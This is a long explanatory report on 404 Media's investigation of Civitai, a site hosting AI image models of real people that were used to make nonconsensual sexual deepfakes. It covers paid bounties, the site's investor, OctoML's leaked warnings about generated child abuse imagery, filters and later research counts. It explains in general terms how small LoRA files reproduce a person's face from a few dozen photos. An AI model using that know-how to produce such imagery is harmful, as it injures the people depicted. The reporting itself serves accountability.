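# 404 Media's investigation of Civitai and the market for AI images of real people

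## Civitai and the first report, August 2023

Civitai is a website where people share the files behind AI image generators. Justin Maier, a software developer in Boise, Idaho, founded it in 2022, and a year later it drew about 10 million visitors a month. Some of the files produce anime characters or fashion photographs, while others reproduce one real person. In August 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that people were using the files of real people to make pornography of them without their consent, and its reporters were still covering Civitai in 2025. By then Civitai had lost a cloud computing supplier and a payment processor, and in May 2025 it banned all files that reproduce real people.

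A deepfake is a synthetic image or video of an identifiable real person, sexual or not. Nonconsensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with AI or with a camera. The reporting on Civitai concerns images that fit both definitions.

### The reporters

404 Media launched in August 2023, and the AI pornography story was among its launch-day pieces. Its four owners, Jason Koebler, Joseph Cox, Samantha Cole and Emanuel Maiberg, had worked together at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, and started the company after Vice declared bankruptcy. Cole and others recount this history in Columbia Journalism Review's *404 Media and the Hopes of Worker-Owned Journalism*. In their launch post, the four promised to "embed in the communities we cover", and much of what they learned about Civitai came from doing that.

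Maiberg wrote most of the Civitai stories. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) dates his reporting on the site to 2023. In the 404 Media podcast episode *Venture Capitalists a16z Fund Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn*, his colleagues credit him with the November 2023 story on "bounties", Civitai's system of paid public requests. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investors backing AI startup linked to nonconsensual porn* (2023) credits him with revealing that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Civitai.

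Cole contributed mostly background. By 404 Media's account, she was the first journalist to uncover deepfakes, in 2017, so the newsroom knew the subject well before Civitai existed. She also appears to have written a companion piece on Mage Space, another image-generating site, since an account named samleecole submitted the extract in Slashdot's *The Community Pushing AI-Generated Porn To 'the Edge of Knowledge'*. The companion piece dealt mainly with fetish art and its makers, and much less with the victims of deepfakes.

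### How the site works

In December 2023, Maier described Civitai's origins in an interview for VentureBeat's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. A friend had shown him Midjourney, a commercial image generator, in August 2022. He found it slow and limited in style, and moved to Stable Diffusion, a generator whose files anyone can download and alter. Hobbyists were already sharing altered versions on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Maier made a model of each member of his family. He thought people needed an easier place to browse models, and opened Civitai that November with 50 of them, which he estimated was everything hobbyists had made in the previous three months. The site had 100,000 users by January and a million by March. By the time of the interview, users were adding 500 models a day, and the company, which had four employees until June, had 15.

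A model's page on Civitai is much like an app store page, with a download count, a star rating and a comment thread where users report faults and the maker answers. Creators also attach searchable tags, one of which was "Celebrity". Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) observed in *Deepfakes on Demand* that the models under this tag usually had a real person's name as their title. Civitai also ranked the people who made them, on what *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) calls a "celebrity-creator leaderboard". The site grades images for explicitness on a five-step scale from PG to XXX and lets users blur images they don't want to see.

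Users pay for activity on Civitai with Buzz, the site's virtual currency. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports a price of 1,000 Buzz to the US dollar. Users spend Buzz on generating images on Civitai's servers, on tips and on bounties.

People can run a Civitai model on the site itself, where the company can see and filter the results, or download it and run it on their own computer or a rented cloud machine, where the company cannot see what they make. Civitai says it launched its own generator in September 2023, after some months of internal testing. When 404 Media published its first report in August, the site was therefore mainly a place to download models, and most of the images people made with them were generated on machines that Civitai did not run.

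### Base models and LoRAs

A base model is a general image generator. Its developers add random noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures and train the model to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise and a written description into a new picture. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and filter its output. Others, including Stability AI with Stable Diffusion and later Black Forest Labs with Flux, let people download the weights, the long lists of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further.

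Further training of the whole model is expensive, and the result is another very large file. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small set of extra numbers that sit on top of them. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a million in all. A LoRA does not store a new grid. It stores two thin strips, say 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, whose product is a correction to the grid:

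W′ = W + BA

Here W is the frozen grid, B and A are the strips, and W′ is the grid the generator uses. Together the strips hold 16,000 numbers, less than 2 percent of the number in the original grid. The "rank" in the name is the width of the strips, in this case 8.

A correction this small is enough for a face because the base model can already draw nearly everything a portrait needs, including skin, hair, bodies, clothes and lamplight. It lacks the particular arrangement of features that makes one person recognizable, which takes little data to supply. Hawkins and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer were enough. Those figures describe the tools of 2025, but Maier's models of his family show that a hobbyist could do something similar in 2022.

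A LoRA is also a separate file that doesn't change the base model, so a user can apply several at once. One might supply a face and another a painting style. The same property made possible the practice 404 Media described.

### What 404 Media found

404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* traced the trade in AI-generated sexual images of celebrities, influencers, YouTubers and athletes. People scraped photographs, many of them from specific Reddit communities, without asking anyone in the pictures. Hobbyists trained models on the photographs and uploaded them to Civitai, some for fun and some for profit. Other websites, popular but until then unreported, sold or gave away the computing power to run such models, so anyone could generate images as fast as they could click.

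The report's download counts are for five models that generate images of sexual acts, poses and anatomy. They range from 8,854 to more than 75,000 and total over 180,000. One maker wrote that the training pictures were public images from Reddit and that using them broke no terms of service, and asked for the model to stay up. Another had trained a model on still frames from the videos of professional adult performers. Both apparently assumed they were free to use any publicly visible picture.

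These download counts show that the sexual models were popular and easy to get, but not how often people used them to make nonconsensual images of identifiable people. Someone who downloaded one of the five may have used it only to depict invented people, and a single download can produce any number of images.

404 Media also spoke to sex workers whose pictures had been used to make the models, and they were terrified of what this would do to their lives. Their complaint is separate from that of the person whose face appears in the image. A deepfake of an actress wrongs the actress, but the body in it may derive from the work of other women, who did not consent either and whom no viewer will recognize. Coverage of deepfakes has mostly overlooked these women. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* notes that even with the old cut-and-paste montages, people rarely talked about the women whose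 heads had been removed.

The reporters consulted Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. Farid considered the problem the same one that had existed since deepfakes first appeared six years before, but with tools that were now easier to get and use. He thought the threat had therefore spread from people with a large digital footprint to "anyone with even a modest digital footprint". He added that money gave people a further reason to make and distribute the images. If a couple of dozen photographs are enough, an ordinary social media account holds enough to put its owner at risk. Later evidence also supports Farid's view that the threat had spread. Maiberg wrote in 2025 that most of the models of real people on Civitai depicted film stars and minor internet celebrities, but that some depicted "completely random, private people".

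### A rule about images, a trade in files

Civitai's Real People Policy stated, "Portraying real people in any mature or suggestive context is strictly prohibited." Maier told VentureBeat that the site's policies predated the critical coverage. 404 Media's first report supports that claim, since it acknowledged that Civitai did not technically allow the practice.

Civitai let users upload models of real people and models of sexual acts, and prohibited only images made by combining the two. A company representative told VentureBeat that software scanned each upload and tagged what the image showed and which models had been used to make it. If a model of a real person appeared alongside a mature label, a human moderator reviewed the image before it became visible. This was a reasonable check for images posted on the site, but it could not detect images that users made at home with downloaded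 models and did not upload.

In online spaces devoted to nonconsensual images, Maiberg saw people link to models on Civitai and explain, "over and over again", how easy it was to use them to make pornography of a streamer or a little-known Instagram user. They generated the pictures on their own machines or on cloud services and posted them to porn sites, Telegram and social media. Civitai's representative conceded that the company had no control over a model after download, but maintained that users could not create or post such content on Civitai itself. That claim is doubtful for the summer of 2023, because 404 Media had seen nonconsensual sexual images on Civitai and on its Discord server. The filters may have improved between August and December, or they may have missed some images.

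Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, give a general reason why sites like this are hard to police: an AI model can both "contain" content and be an open-ended tool. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks a rule, but whether a model of an actress's likeness is used to make a film poster or pornography depends on the person who later uses it. Neither of the two files 404 Media described was itself a nonconsensual image.

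Civitai could have banned explicit content altogether, as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 did. When VentureBeat reporter Sharon Goldman asked Maier why he had not, he cited the parable in the Gospel of Matthew in which servants must let the weeds grow so that they don't pull up the wheat. He also argued that a model uses overlapping knowledge of anatomy to make explicit and other images. He said that hobbyists who trained models for pornography had improved faces and hands for everyone, and that when Stability AI removed nudity from its training data, the new model could not draw people well.

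Even if all of this is true, it justifies only the sexual models, because a generator can learn to draw good hands without a model of one particular streamer. For the models of real people, Maier pointed to a different safeguard. Anyone could ask Civitai to take their likeness down, and he said people rarely did. That is weak evidence that people were content, because a person first has to learn that the model exists, and someone with a few thousand followers has little reason to look for herself on a site for AI hobbyists. The case for keeping both kinds of model was therefore much weaker than the case for keeping either one alone.

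### How common was it?

404 Media had seen the images, could point to the models, and had found people openly discussing the method. A few well-documented cases were enough to show that the practice existed and that the method was easy, but not to show how much of Civitai's traffic served this purpose. Reporters who spend months in forums for nonconsensual pornography will see a lot of it, regardless of how common it is elsewhere. When 404 Media wrote in August 2023 that the problem was "far worse than has been previously reported", it was inferring the scale from the popularity of the tools and had no count of the images.

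In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Goldman quotes Maier as saying that bad actors were "such a small portion" of what people used the site for, and that they were making Civitai an easy target. Civitai's public relations firm had proposed the interview. Maier objected in particular to a figure in 404 Media's later coverage that put 60 percent of the site's content as NSFW ("not safe for work", or explicit). He said it came from 50,000 images made in June 2023, while the generator was still in testing. The company's own figure for posted content rated PG-13 or above was less than 20 percent.

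The two percentages are hardly comparable. One describes a sample from a test period, and the other describes what users chose to post months later, when they were generating 3 million images a day. Neither separates pictures of real people from pictures of invented ones. Civitai's figure also leaves out the images at issue, which people made on their own computers and posted elsewhere, so Maier was no better placed than 404 Media to know how many there were.

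He may well have been right that most of his users were harmless hobbyists. But the site had 10 million visitors a month, so a misuse rate of 1 percent would mean 100,000 people, and it could still have been their main supplier.

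## Bounties, the investor and the cloud provider, November and December 2023

In August 2023, Civitai users could download only models that other people had chosen to make, but by November they could offer rewards for new ones. Civitai called these requests bounties, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many were for models of real people.

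### How a bounty works

The person posting a bounty writes a title and a description, attaches reference images and sets a reward in Buzz. Other users make what the poster requested and submit their entries, and the poster awards the Buzz to the best one. A reward of 5,000 Buzz, for example, would cost the poster $5.

A Civitai representative told VentureBeat that only the person who posted a bounty could see the entries. To share the winning model on the site, the poster had to add at least three sample images, which went through the same filters and human review as any other posted picture. This left a large gap, because a poster who wanted the model for private use didn't have to submit samples, and three ordinary portraits would have passed the review anyway.

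Maier dated the idea for bounties to December 2022, when people were already contacting model makers on Discord or Patreon and offering them tips. Bounties moved that trade onto Civitai, where a request could reach many makers at once. Ghosh and colleagues found no equivalent on similar sites such as PixAI and TensorArt, where users mainly share and remix each other's work.

Bounties probably made little difference for film stars, because fans were already training models of them for free. Bounties mattered more for people without fans. Previously, someone who wanted a model of an acquaintance had to learn to train one or find a maker willing to do it. A bounty showed the request to people who already had the skill and offered them a reward for fulfilling it.

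Bounties also gave Civitai a financial interest in the requests. Users could earn Buzz by completing bounties and by reporting images that broke the rules, but they could also buy it with real money, unlike the Reddit karma points to which VentureBeat compared it. A bounty brought Civitai new income only if it was paid for with purchased Buzz. 404 Media's claim that Civitai profited from the trade is therefore sound in principle, though the sums are unknown.

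### Who the requests were for

Most of the bounties for real people that 404 Media saw were for celebrities and social media influencers, "almost exclusively women". At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online. Civitai's checks had not stopped that request from being posted, though one case is not enough to tell how common such requests were.

Civitai's rules allowed requests for someone's likeness, which were not in themselves requests for pornography. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* summarized the November findings more strongly, describing deepfakes that were in many cases sexual. Reporters could not see what posters did with models they received privately, and Civitai could see little of it.

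404 Media spoke to an Instagram influencer who was the subject of one bounty. People had misused her image for years, but she had never thought of this form of misuse. "I don't know what measures I could take," she said, and she worried about the effect on her mental health.

Maier told VentureBeat that Civitai removed the bounty after seeing that she was concerned, and that she had never contacted the company. He offered this as evidence that people had recourse, and said Civitai was working on a way for people to claim their own likeness. But Civitai acted because it had read about her objection in the press, and newspapers were unlikely to quote the subject of the private-person bounty.

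### The investor

The same week, Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* that the venture capital firm had led Civitai's $5.1 million seed round, a startup's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, was an early investor in Facebook and Lyft.

The firm regularly announces its investments but had not announced this one. Maiberg found five openings at Civitai, all more than 30 days old, on the firm's jobs board for companies it has funded. The firm did not reply to his request for comment. When 404 Media asked Civitai over Discord, a community manager said an announcement would come shortly. Civitai published a press release confirming the investment minutes after the inquiry. Boing Boing, which covered the story on November 14, called the rushed announcement "funny" and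 noted that it had gone to a friendlier venue.

The listings suggest that the firm had invested by mid-October. They do not show whether it invested before or after 404 Media's first report in August, and the firm has not said. The timing matters for judging the decision because, after the report, an investor could have read about the problem instead of having to discover it by looking through the site.

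### What OctoML knew

Civitai's image generator depended on OctoML, a Seattle startup that helped businesses run machine learning models and had raised $132 million, far more than Civitai. When someone typed a description into the generator, Civitai sent it to OctoML, which ran the chosen model on Amazon Web Services servers and sent back the picture.

This arrangement weakened Civitai's main defense, which was that it could not control a model once someone had downloaded it. That was true, but here users generated images without downloading anything. Every request first passed through the systems of both Civitai and OctoML, and either company could have refused it.

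404 Media published its story about OctoML on December 5, 2023, based on leaked documents and Slack messages. In the messages, an OctoML co-founder warned colleagues that some of the images the company was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". The co-founder said a short and fairly innocent description had been enough to produce them. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) adds that the warning concerned the third most downloaded model on Civitai, which was labeled mostly safe for work.

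404 Media also saw requests from users who were trying to make sexual images of children, and others for sexual images of real adults. The leak indicated that at least one popular model could also produce illegal or abusive images for users who did not want them, a problem that punishing users for bad requests would not address.

The messages are good evidence of what OctoML knew. Employees discussed the legal risk repeatedly in a Slack channel devoted to AI ethics, and many had misgivings about the work. The co-founder's message was not a legal opinion, however, and it describes particular images without estimating how many there were. 404 Media also noted that American courts had not broadly tested the legality of AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

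OctoML decided to keep the contract but stop publicizing it. The company had previously held a roundtable event with Civitai. For public relations reasons, it now described Civitai's use of its service in a case study on its website without naming Civitai. Until the leak, the main effect of the discussion seems to have been that outsiders were less likely to learn of the connection.

### Five days in December

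Civitai added two safeguards to its generator on the Tuesday the story appeared. 404 Media covered that week's events in *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

The first safeguard blocked requests that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. When 404 Media tested it on Thursday, it stopped requests naming two very famous singers. The generator still produced nonconsensual sexual images of other celebrities, even though a Civitai representative had told VentureBeat, in an interview published on Wednesday, that users could not create such content on the platform. A list of names also does not protect private people, who will never be on it.

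The second safeguard was an embedding, a small file that changes what a model produces, much as an extra word in the description would. It steered the model away from drawing children. Civitai already offered a similar embedding that users could choose to apply for less explicit results, but the new one was compulsory, and the system added it whenever a request seemed to have a mature theme. Civitai said the embedding would prevent images of children, or push the model in that direction as far as the technology allowed. It could not rule out such images entirely.

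By 8:30 p.m. Greenwich time on December 5, Civitai had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. One user wrote on Discord that day that they had noticed it the night before, so it had probably been running for about a day. Civitai said its users generated 3 million images daily. If both figures are right, the system was treating nearly half of all requests as mature. Some of those were surely false alarms, since a keyword filter also catches harmless descriptions. Even so, the number suggests that explicit images were more than a marginal interest on the site.

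OctoML then added its own filter, which blocked all explicit images, including those of fictional adults. A Civitai community manager told users that the filter was "very conservative" and would probably block safe pictures as well. When the filter blocked an image, the user saw a notice that named OctoML and linked to the company's contact form in case of a mistake. On another page, Civitai said it was looking for a provider "who believes in the open source way" and again directed users to OctoML.

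Users also complained on the page. One wrote that 90 percent of the site was NSFW, and another that explicit content was what made Civitai unique. These are annoyed customers' impressions, but they show what some users valued about the site.

OctoML had at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai, according to Engadget. By Saturday, December 9, it had changed its mind, and it told 404 Media that it was ending the relationship in keeping with its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI". The main change over those few days was that the public had learned about the images, which OctoML had known about before the story appeared.

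Civitai declined to comment to 404 Media. In their accounts of the week, PetaPixel and Engadget mentioned Amazon's servers and Andreessen Horowitz's investment, but neither included a statement from Amazon or Andreessen Horowitz.

On Saturday morning Civitai announced that it had found a possible new provider and that explicit generation might return the next day. One of its later suppliers was Salad, a company that rents PC gamers' idle graphics cards. PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* reported that Salad paid its members in game codes and gift cards and opted them into adult content by default. Civitai and Salad would not tell 404 Media how many images the arrangement had produced. The same reporting, which also circulated as *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop*, found that Civitai's celebrity filter remained easy to get around until April 2024.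 OctoML's departure embarrassed Civitai, but the company could buy computing power elsewhere.

OctoML renamed itself OctoAI in 2024, and Nvidia bought it later that year, as GeekWire's *Chip giant Nvidia acquires OctoAI, a Seattle startup* reported.

### Maier's defense

Maier's interview with VentureBeat appeared the day after the leak. He described a small company that was trying hard but whose rules had not kept up with its growth. He said half of its 15 employees worked on moderation. Civitai had a three-strikes policy for most violations but immediately banned anyone who uploaded sexual images of minors. It used Amazon's image recognition software to find those images. It also prohibited all photorealistic pictures of minors, sexual or not, which is stricter than the law requires.

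There is no reason to think he was insincere. Goldman, in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai, an AI platform accused of deepfakes*, wrote that he described himself as "not a huge fan of pornography" and that she believed he was doing his best. But the generator made 3 million images a day, roughly 400,000 for each of the seven or eight moderators, so software had to do nearly all the moderation. The tests in December showed how much it missed.

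Maier put the share of posts rated PG-13 or above at less than 20 percent, but 404 Media reported that the leaked messages and other data showed a service used mostly for pornography. Both can be true, because posting an image exposes it to Civitai's moderators and other users, and people may well have posted images such as landscapes and kept the pornography to themselves. OctoML handled the requests whether or not anyone posted the results, so it was better placed to judge how people used the generator. The 1.4 million images from December 5 also suggest that they used it mostly for pornography.

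Maier also argued for openness because he believed that hobbyists with free access to models had taken image generation further than Stability AI had with hundreds of millions of dollars. Christoph Schuhmann, who created the image database behind many of these generators, told the Associated Press that he thought AI would be safer and fairer if the whole public could work on it, rather than only a few powerful companies.

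These are serious arguments for letting people download and alter models, but they do not justify what OctoML was doing. A generator that a company runs on rented servers for paying customers is a commercial service, and filtering its output doesn't stop anyone from studying or improving a model at home. Civitai in effect conceded this when it added two filters in a day, and it could have launched the generator with them in September.

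### Stanford's criticism and the Thorn pledge

Two weeks later, researchers also criticized Civitai. On December 20 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, published a report by its chief technologist, David Thiel. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) write in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Thiel had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION, Schuhmann's index of 5.8 billion online pictures. Developers had used LAION to train Stable Diffusion and other generators.

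Researchers had assumed that generators produced images like those that had alarmed OctoML by combining what they had learned separately about how children look and how adult pornography looks. Thiel's report showed that some models had also learned from pictures of real abuse. The 3,200 images were a tiny fraction of the index, but he thought they probably influenced what the models could produce, and some victims appeared in them many times.

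Thiel wanted legitimate sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. He named Civitai as an example of a site that lacked safeguards against making images of children. This criticism was somewhat harsh on Civitai's generator, which had just gained a safeguard in the new embedding, but fair about its downloads, which the embedding did not affect. Civitai did not answer the Associated Press's requests for comment.

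Four months later, Civitai formally committed to a set of principles called Safety by Design. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, had drawn them up with another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human. Thorn (2024) announced on April 23 that Civitai had signed, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. In its press release, Civitai promised progress updates every three months, while most of the larger companies agreed only to annual ones.

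404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* called the initiative "woefully inadequate" and described it as a way for companies to appear to act while they pursued new revenue. The later progress reports support part of that criticism. The companies supplied the figures and Thorn did not audit them, but they are specific enough to show where Civitai had and had not acted.

Most of the progress was on the generator. In the first year, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Civitai detected 338,292 requests that violated its rules on the sexual exploitation of children and showed users about 1.7 million warnings. Human reviewers confirmed 191 generated images as child sexual abuse material, and Civitai reported all of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. The number of confirmed images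 may be low because the filters stopped nearly every attempt, or because Civitai missed some images, since it put the accuracy of its image detectors at only 75 to 80 percent.

The earlier *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) covers the period to January 2025. By then Civitai had detected 252,511 violating requests, which the company said was 0.027 percent of all requests. That implies more than 900 million requests in about nine months.

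Civitai had changed much less about the models it offered for download. By April 2025 it had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce sexual images of children. It kept their digital fingerprints so that nobody could upload the same files again. But it generally learned of such models from user reports, after publication. It did not test new models before hosting them and had not tested the ones it already hosted. Civitai blamed a lack of automated tools and hardware, and expected to launch a trial system later in 2025.

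Civitai also still hosted the older Stable Diffusion version that Thiel had wanted sites to withdraw, along with many models built on it. For its own generator, Civitai used what it called semi-permeable membranes, small additions that work rather like a LoRA but suppress a concept instead of adding one. It was testing them on the downloadable models but had covered only one series. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) found that sites across the industry that host other people's models were also not consistently checking them before making them available.

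## What researchers measured, 2022 to early 2025

In 2023 most of what the public knew about Civitai came from 404 Media's reporting and the company's own statements. Outside researchers could check both, because Civitai lets other people's software read much of its data, including each model's tags, upload date, downloads and tips. Wei and Zhu (2024) collected data on 87,042 models and 2.7 million images from the site's first year. By January 2025 the site had about 231,000 models, and researchers had begun to count those that reproduced real people and the bounties offered for them.

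### The number of models

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, listed every Civitai model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024, and found 34,439. Eighty percent of them were LoRAs. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times in total, an average of about 433 times each.

Makers choose their own tags, so this count could be too high or too low. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a University of Zurich study, instead used Civitai's own "person of interest" flag. It found the flag on 33,804 LoRAs and similar add-on files, about 15 percent of all such files on the site. The two totals are almost the same, so neither is likely to be far wrong. After cleaning up the models' names, which makers often disguised, the Zurich researchers counted 16,078 different people.

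Demand was spread across many models. The 100 most popular in the Oxford data account for about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total, and the other 34,000 or so averaged nearly 400 downloads each.

The supply came from far fewer people, with only 2,804 users having uploaded a "Celebrity" model. Half of them had uploaded just one, and those uploads make up 4 percent of the models. The other half averaged more than 20 each, and one user had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest that banning a small number of users could slow the supply considerably.

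The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. In December 2024, users uploaded almost 2,400 of them. The monthly number jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. Flux produced better images than earlier open models and was cheap to customize. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs the researchers examined on Civitai depicted real people. The timing suggests that Flux caused much of the jump. Some of the long-term rise may be an artifact, though, because the researchers could count only models still available when they collected the data.

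### Who the models depicted

404 Media had described the people in the bounties it saw as "almost exclusively women". Tags are a poor way to test this, because four out of five "Celebrity" models were tagged neither "female" nor "male". Hawkins and colleagues therefore manually reviewed 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models. They judged about 2,080 to be models of real people, and 96 percent of those depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

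Most of the people in the top 100 were famous. Forty-six worked in film or television, 25 worked in music, 14 were adult performers and 13 were internet personalities. Some people further down the list had much smaller followings, and at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers. Makers had tagged 1,165 of the "Celebrity" models with Instagram, 504 with YouTube, 317 with Twitch and 287 with TikTok.

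This partly supports Hany Farid's warning that anyone with a modest digital footprint was now at risk. But counting public models is a bad way to find private people, because someone who trains a model of a classmate has little reason to publish it, and strangers have little reason to download it. The Oxford data can show that models of some obscure people were on the site, but they are very little help in estimating how many others had been modeled in private.

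### What the bounties asked for

Ghosh and colleagues, at Indiana University and Stanford, saved and studied the pages of 4,847 bounties posted between October 15, 2023 and January 30, 2025, nearly every public bounty since the feature began. About three in five asked for a LoRA, and most of the rest asked for finished images. Posters had awarded the reward in 84 percent of cases.

The researchers first sorted the bounties by explicitness, using Civitai's ratings of the example images that posters attached. They counted a bounty as NSFW if any of its images was rated R, X or XXX. By this measure, 43 percent of the bounties were NSFW. Adding those that asked for explicit material only in words brought the share to 48 percent. The share grew over time, and from September 2024 more than half of each week's new bounties were NSFW.

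To find requests for real people, the researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. It assigned each of the 2,752 bounties without explicit pictures to a theme, based on the bounty's text and images. On a sample of 150 that a person had also labeled, the agreement score was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4.1 flagged 315 bounties as requests for real people. A human annotator checked them all and removed 16, leaving 299.

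The explicit bounties needed a different method because OpenAI's models refused to process the pictures. GPT-4.1 received only the bounties' titles and descriptions. It flagged 31 bounties, and the annotator kept 24.

In total, 323 bounties, or 6.7 percent, requested real people. Of these, 289 (89 percent) were for women and 31 were for men. The share for women was slightly lower than among the models but close to what 404 Media described. Actors were by far the largest group.

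The 6.7 percent figure is harder to reconcile with the tone of the coverage. 404 Media wrote in November 2023 that "many of the bounties" sought to recreate celebrities and influencers. There were many in absolute terms, and the share may have been higher in the feature's first weeks, when the reporters were looking. But over the whole period, requests for real people were a small minority, and requests for fictional characters were more than four times as common.

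Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual, compared with about half in the rest of the marketplace. Most people who wanted a model of an actress may have wanted it for something innocent, or they may have known that Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and kept quiet about their plans. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because both kinds of poster can submit the same request with the same photographs.

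The figure of 24 is also probably too low. If a poster attached explicit pictures of a real woman but did not name her or describe her as real in the text, GPT-4.1 could not detect that she was real. The annotator checked only the bounties GPT-4.1 had flagged, so the count leaves out any it missed.

In four cases, the poster claimed to be the person in the pictures or that person's spouse. One made the claim only after other users questioned the ethics of his request. He said that the woman in the example images was his wife and that the bounty was therefore acceptable. Civitai had no procedure for checking this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

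### How much money changed hands

Researchers measured only small payments on Civitai, which 404 Media had reported was profiting from nonconsensual pornography. Hawkins and colleagues found that "Celebrity" models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. In the bounty study, the average reward was $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others, and all the rewards together came to about $27,000. If the 323 requests for real people paid at a similar rate, they were worth less than $2,000 in total.

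Some posters also discussed paying several makers through unofficial channels, so makers received more than the recorded sums. Civitai may have earned less cash from the bounties than those sums, since posters may not have bought all of their Buzz.

These sums are so small that few people can have made a living from models of celebrities, at least through Civitai. The uploader with 975 models presumably had a motive other than earning four cents per model. Tips and bounties also cannot have been an important source of revenue for a company with $5.1 million in venture funding. The models were probably worth more to Civitai because they attracted visitors, who might then buy Buzz to generate images on the site. 404 Media's claim about profit may be right, but neither study measured that spending, so the published figures do not show how much Civitai earned.

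### The rules and their enforcement

The abstract of *Deepfakes on Demand* says the models violated the terms of service of the platforms that hosted them, but the body of the paper reaches a different conclusion about Civitai. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, so models of real people on that site probably did break its rules. Civitai's policy restricted images. It said the site did not "condone" depicting people in ways they had not agreed to, but it did not explicitly forbid models of people who had not consented. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that if the sample images on a model's page complied with the policy, the model went against the policy's intent "but not [the] wording".

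The body of the paper is more convincing than the abstract on this point, and the difference affects what Civitai can fairly be blamed for. The 34,439 models were on the site mainly because its rules allowed them, so better enforcement would have left most of them in place.

Among the models the researchers labeled by hand, Civitai hosted 1,884 of real people and Hugging Face hosted 197. Hugging Face seems to have removed models mostly when someone complained, so its stricter rule can't explain the whole difference. Civitai's users were also more interested in pictures of people to begin with.

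Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) worded the point about terms more carefully in their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, writing that sexual uses of the models broke the rules. But their subtitle overstated the evidence by describing the models as "intended for the creation of non-consensual, sexualised images of women". Some plainly were. Makers had tagged 4,998 of them "sexy" and 2,975 with a word for a pornographic performer, and one description warned that the training pictures had been explicit. But even if no model carried more than one of the sexual tags the researchers counted, those tags would cover only about a quarter of the total. Makers had a reason to leave such tags off, so the real share may be much higher, but the data do not establish that the models in general were intended for this use.

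Between August 17 and 22, 2024, Civitai changed its terms to prohibit bounties for depictions of real people, but it continued to host finished models of them. Flux was expanding the supply of those models that same month. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests over more than 15 months, while users uploaded several times that number of "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone.

Civitai also did not enforce the ban thoroughly. Ghosh and colleagues report that bounties for real people, both explicit and not, were still on the site when they wrote their paper, published in January 2026. This does not show how many were new, and leaving old requests up is a lesser failure than accepting new ones. But Civitai could have found and removed most of them, because it had already marked them itself.

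The marking was a notice on the bounty's page that permitted only work-safe images and noncommercial use, out of respect for the person depicted, and explained how that person could ask for the bounty's removal. It appeared on 85.6 percent of the non-explicit requests for real people but on only 58.3 percent of the explicit ones. There were just 24 explicit requests, so a few cases either way would change the second percentage a lot. Ten of them lacked the notice. The other 14 are arguably worse, because Civitai had left them up even though the notice appeared on the same page as a plainly explicit request.

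Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors more strictly, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. They also cite the company's report that it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. A search of names and tags would miss models whose makers had hidden their purpose, and Civitai later removed some models that could produce such material. But the comparison suggests that Civitai could also have kept out most openly labeled models of real people if it had chosen to.

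### How explicit the site was

Maier had answered 404 Media's figure of 60 percent NSFW with the company's own figure of less than 20 percent, as Goldman reported.

The Zurich study used Civitai's own ratings to measure the share of NSFW images among more than 40 million posted in 2023 and 2024. It counted everything rated above PG as NSFW, as the company did. The share rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent by the end of December 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* also cites earlier work by Palmini and colleagues, who found 56 percent for October 2023, two months before Maier's interview.

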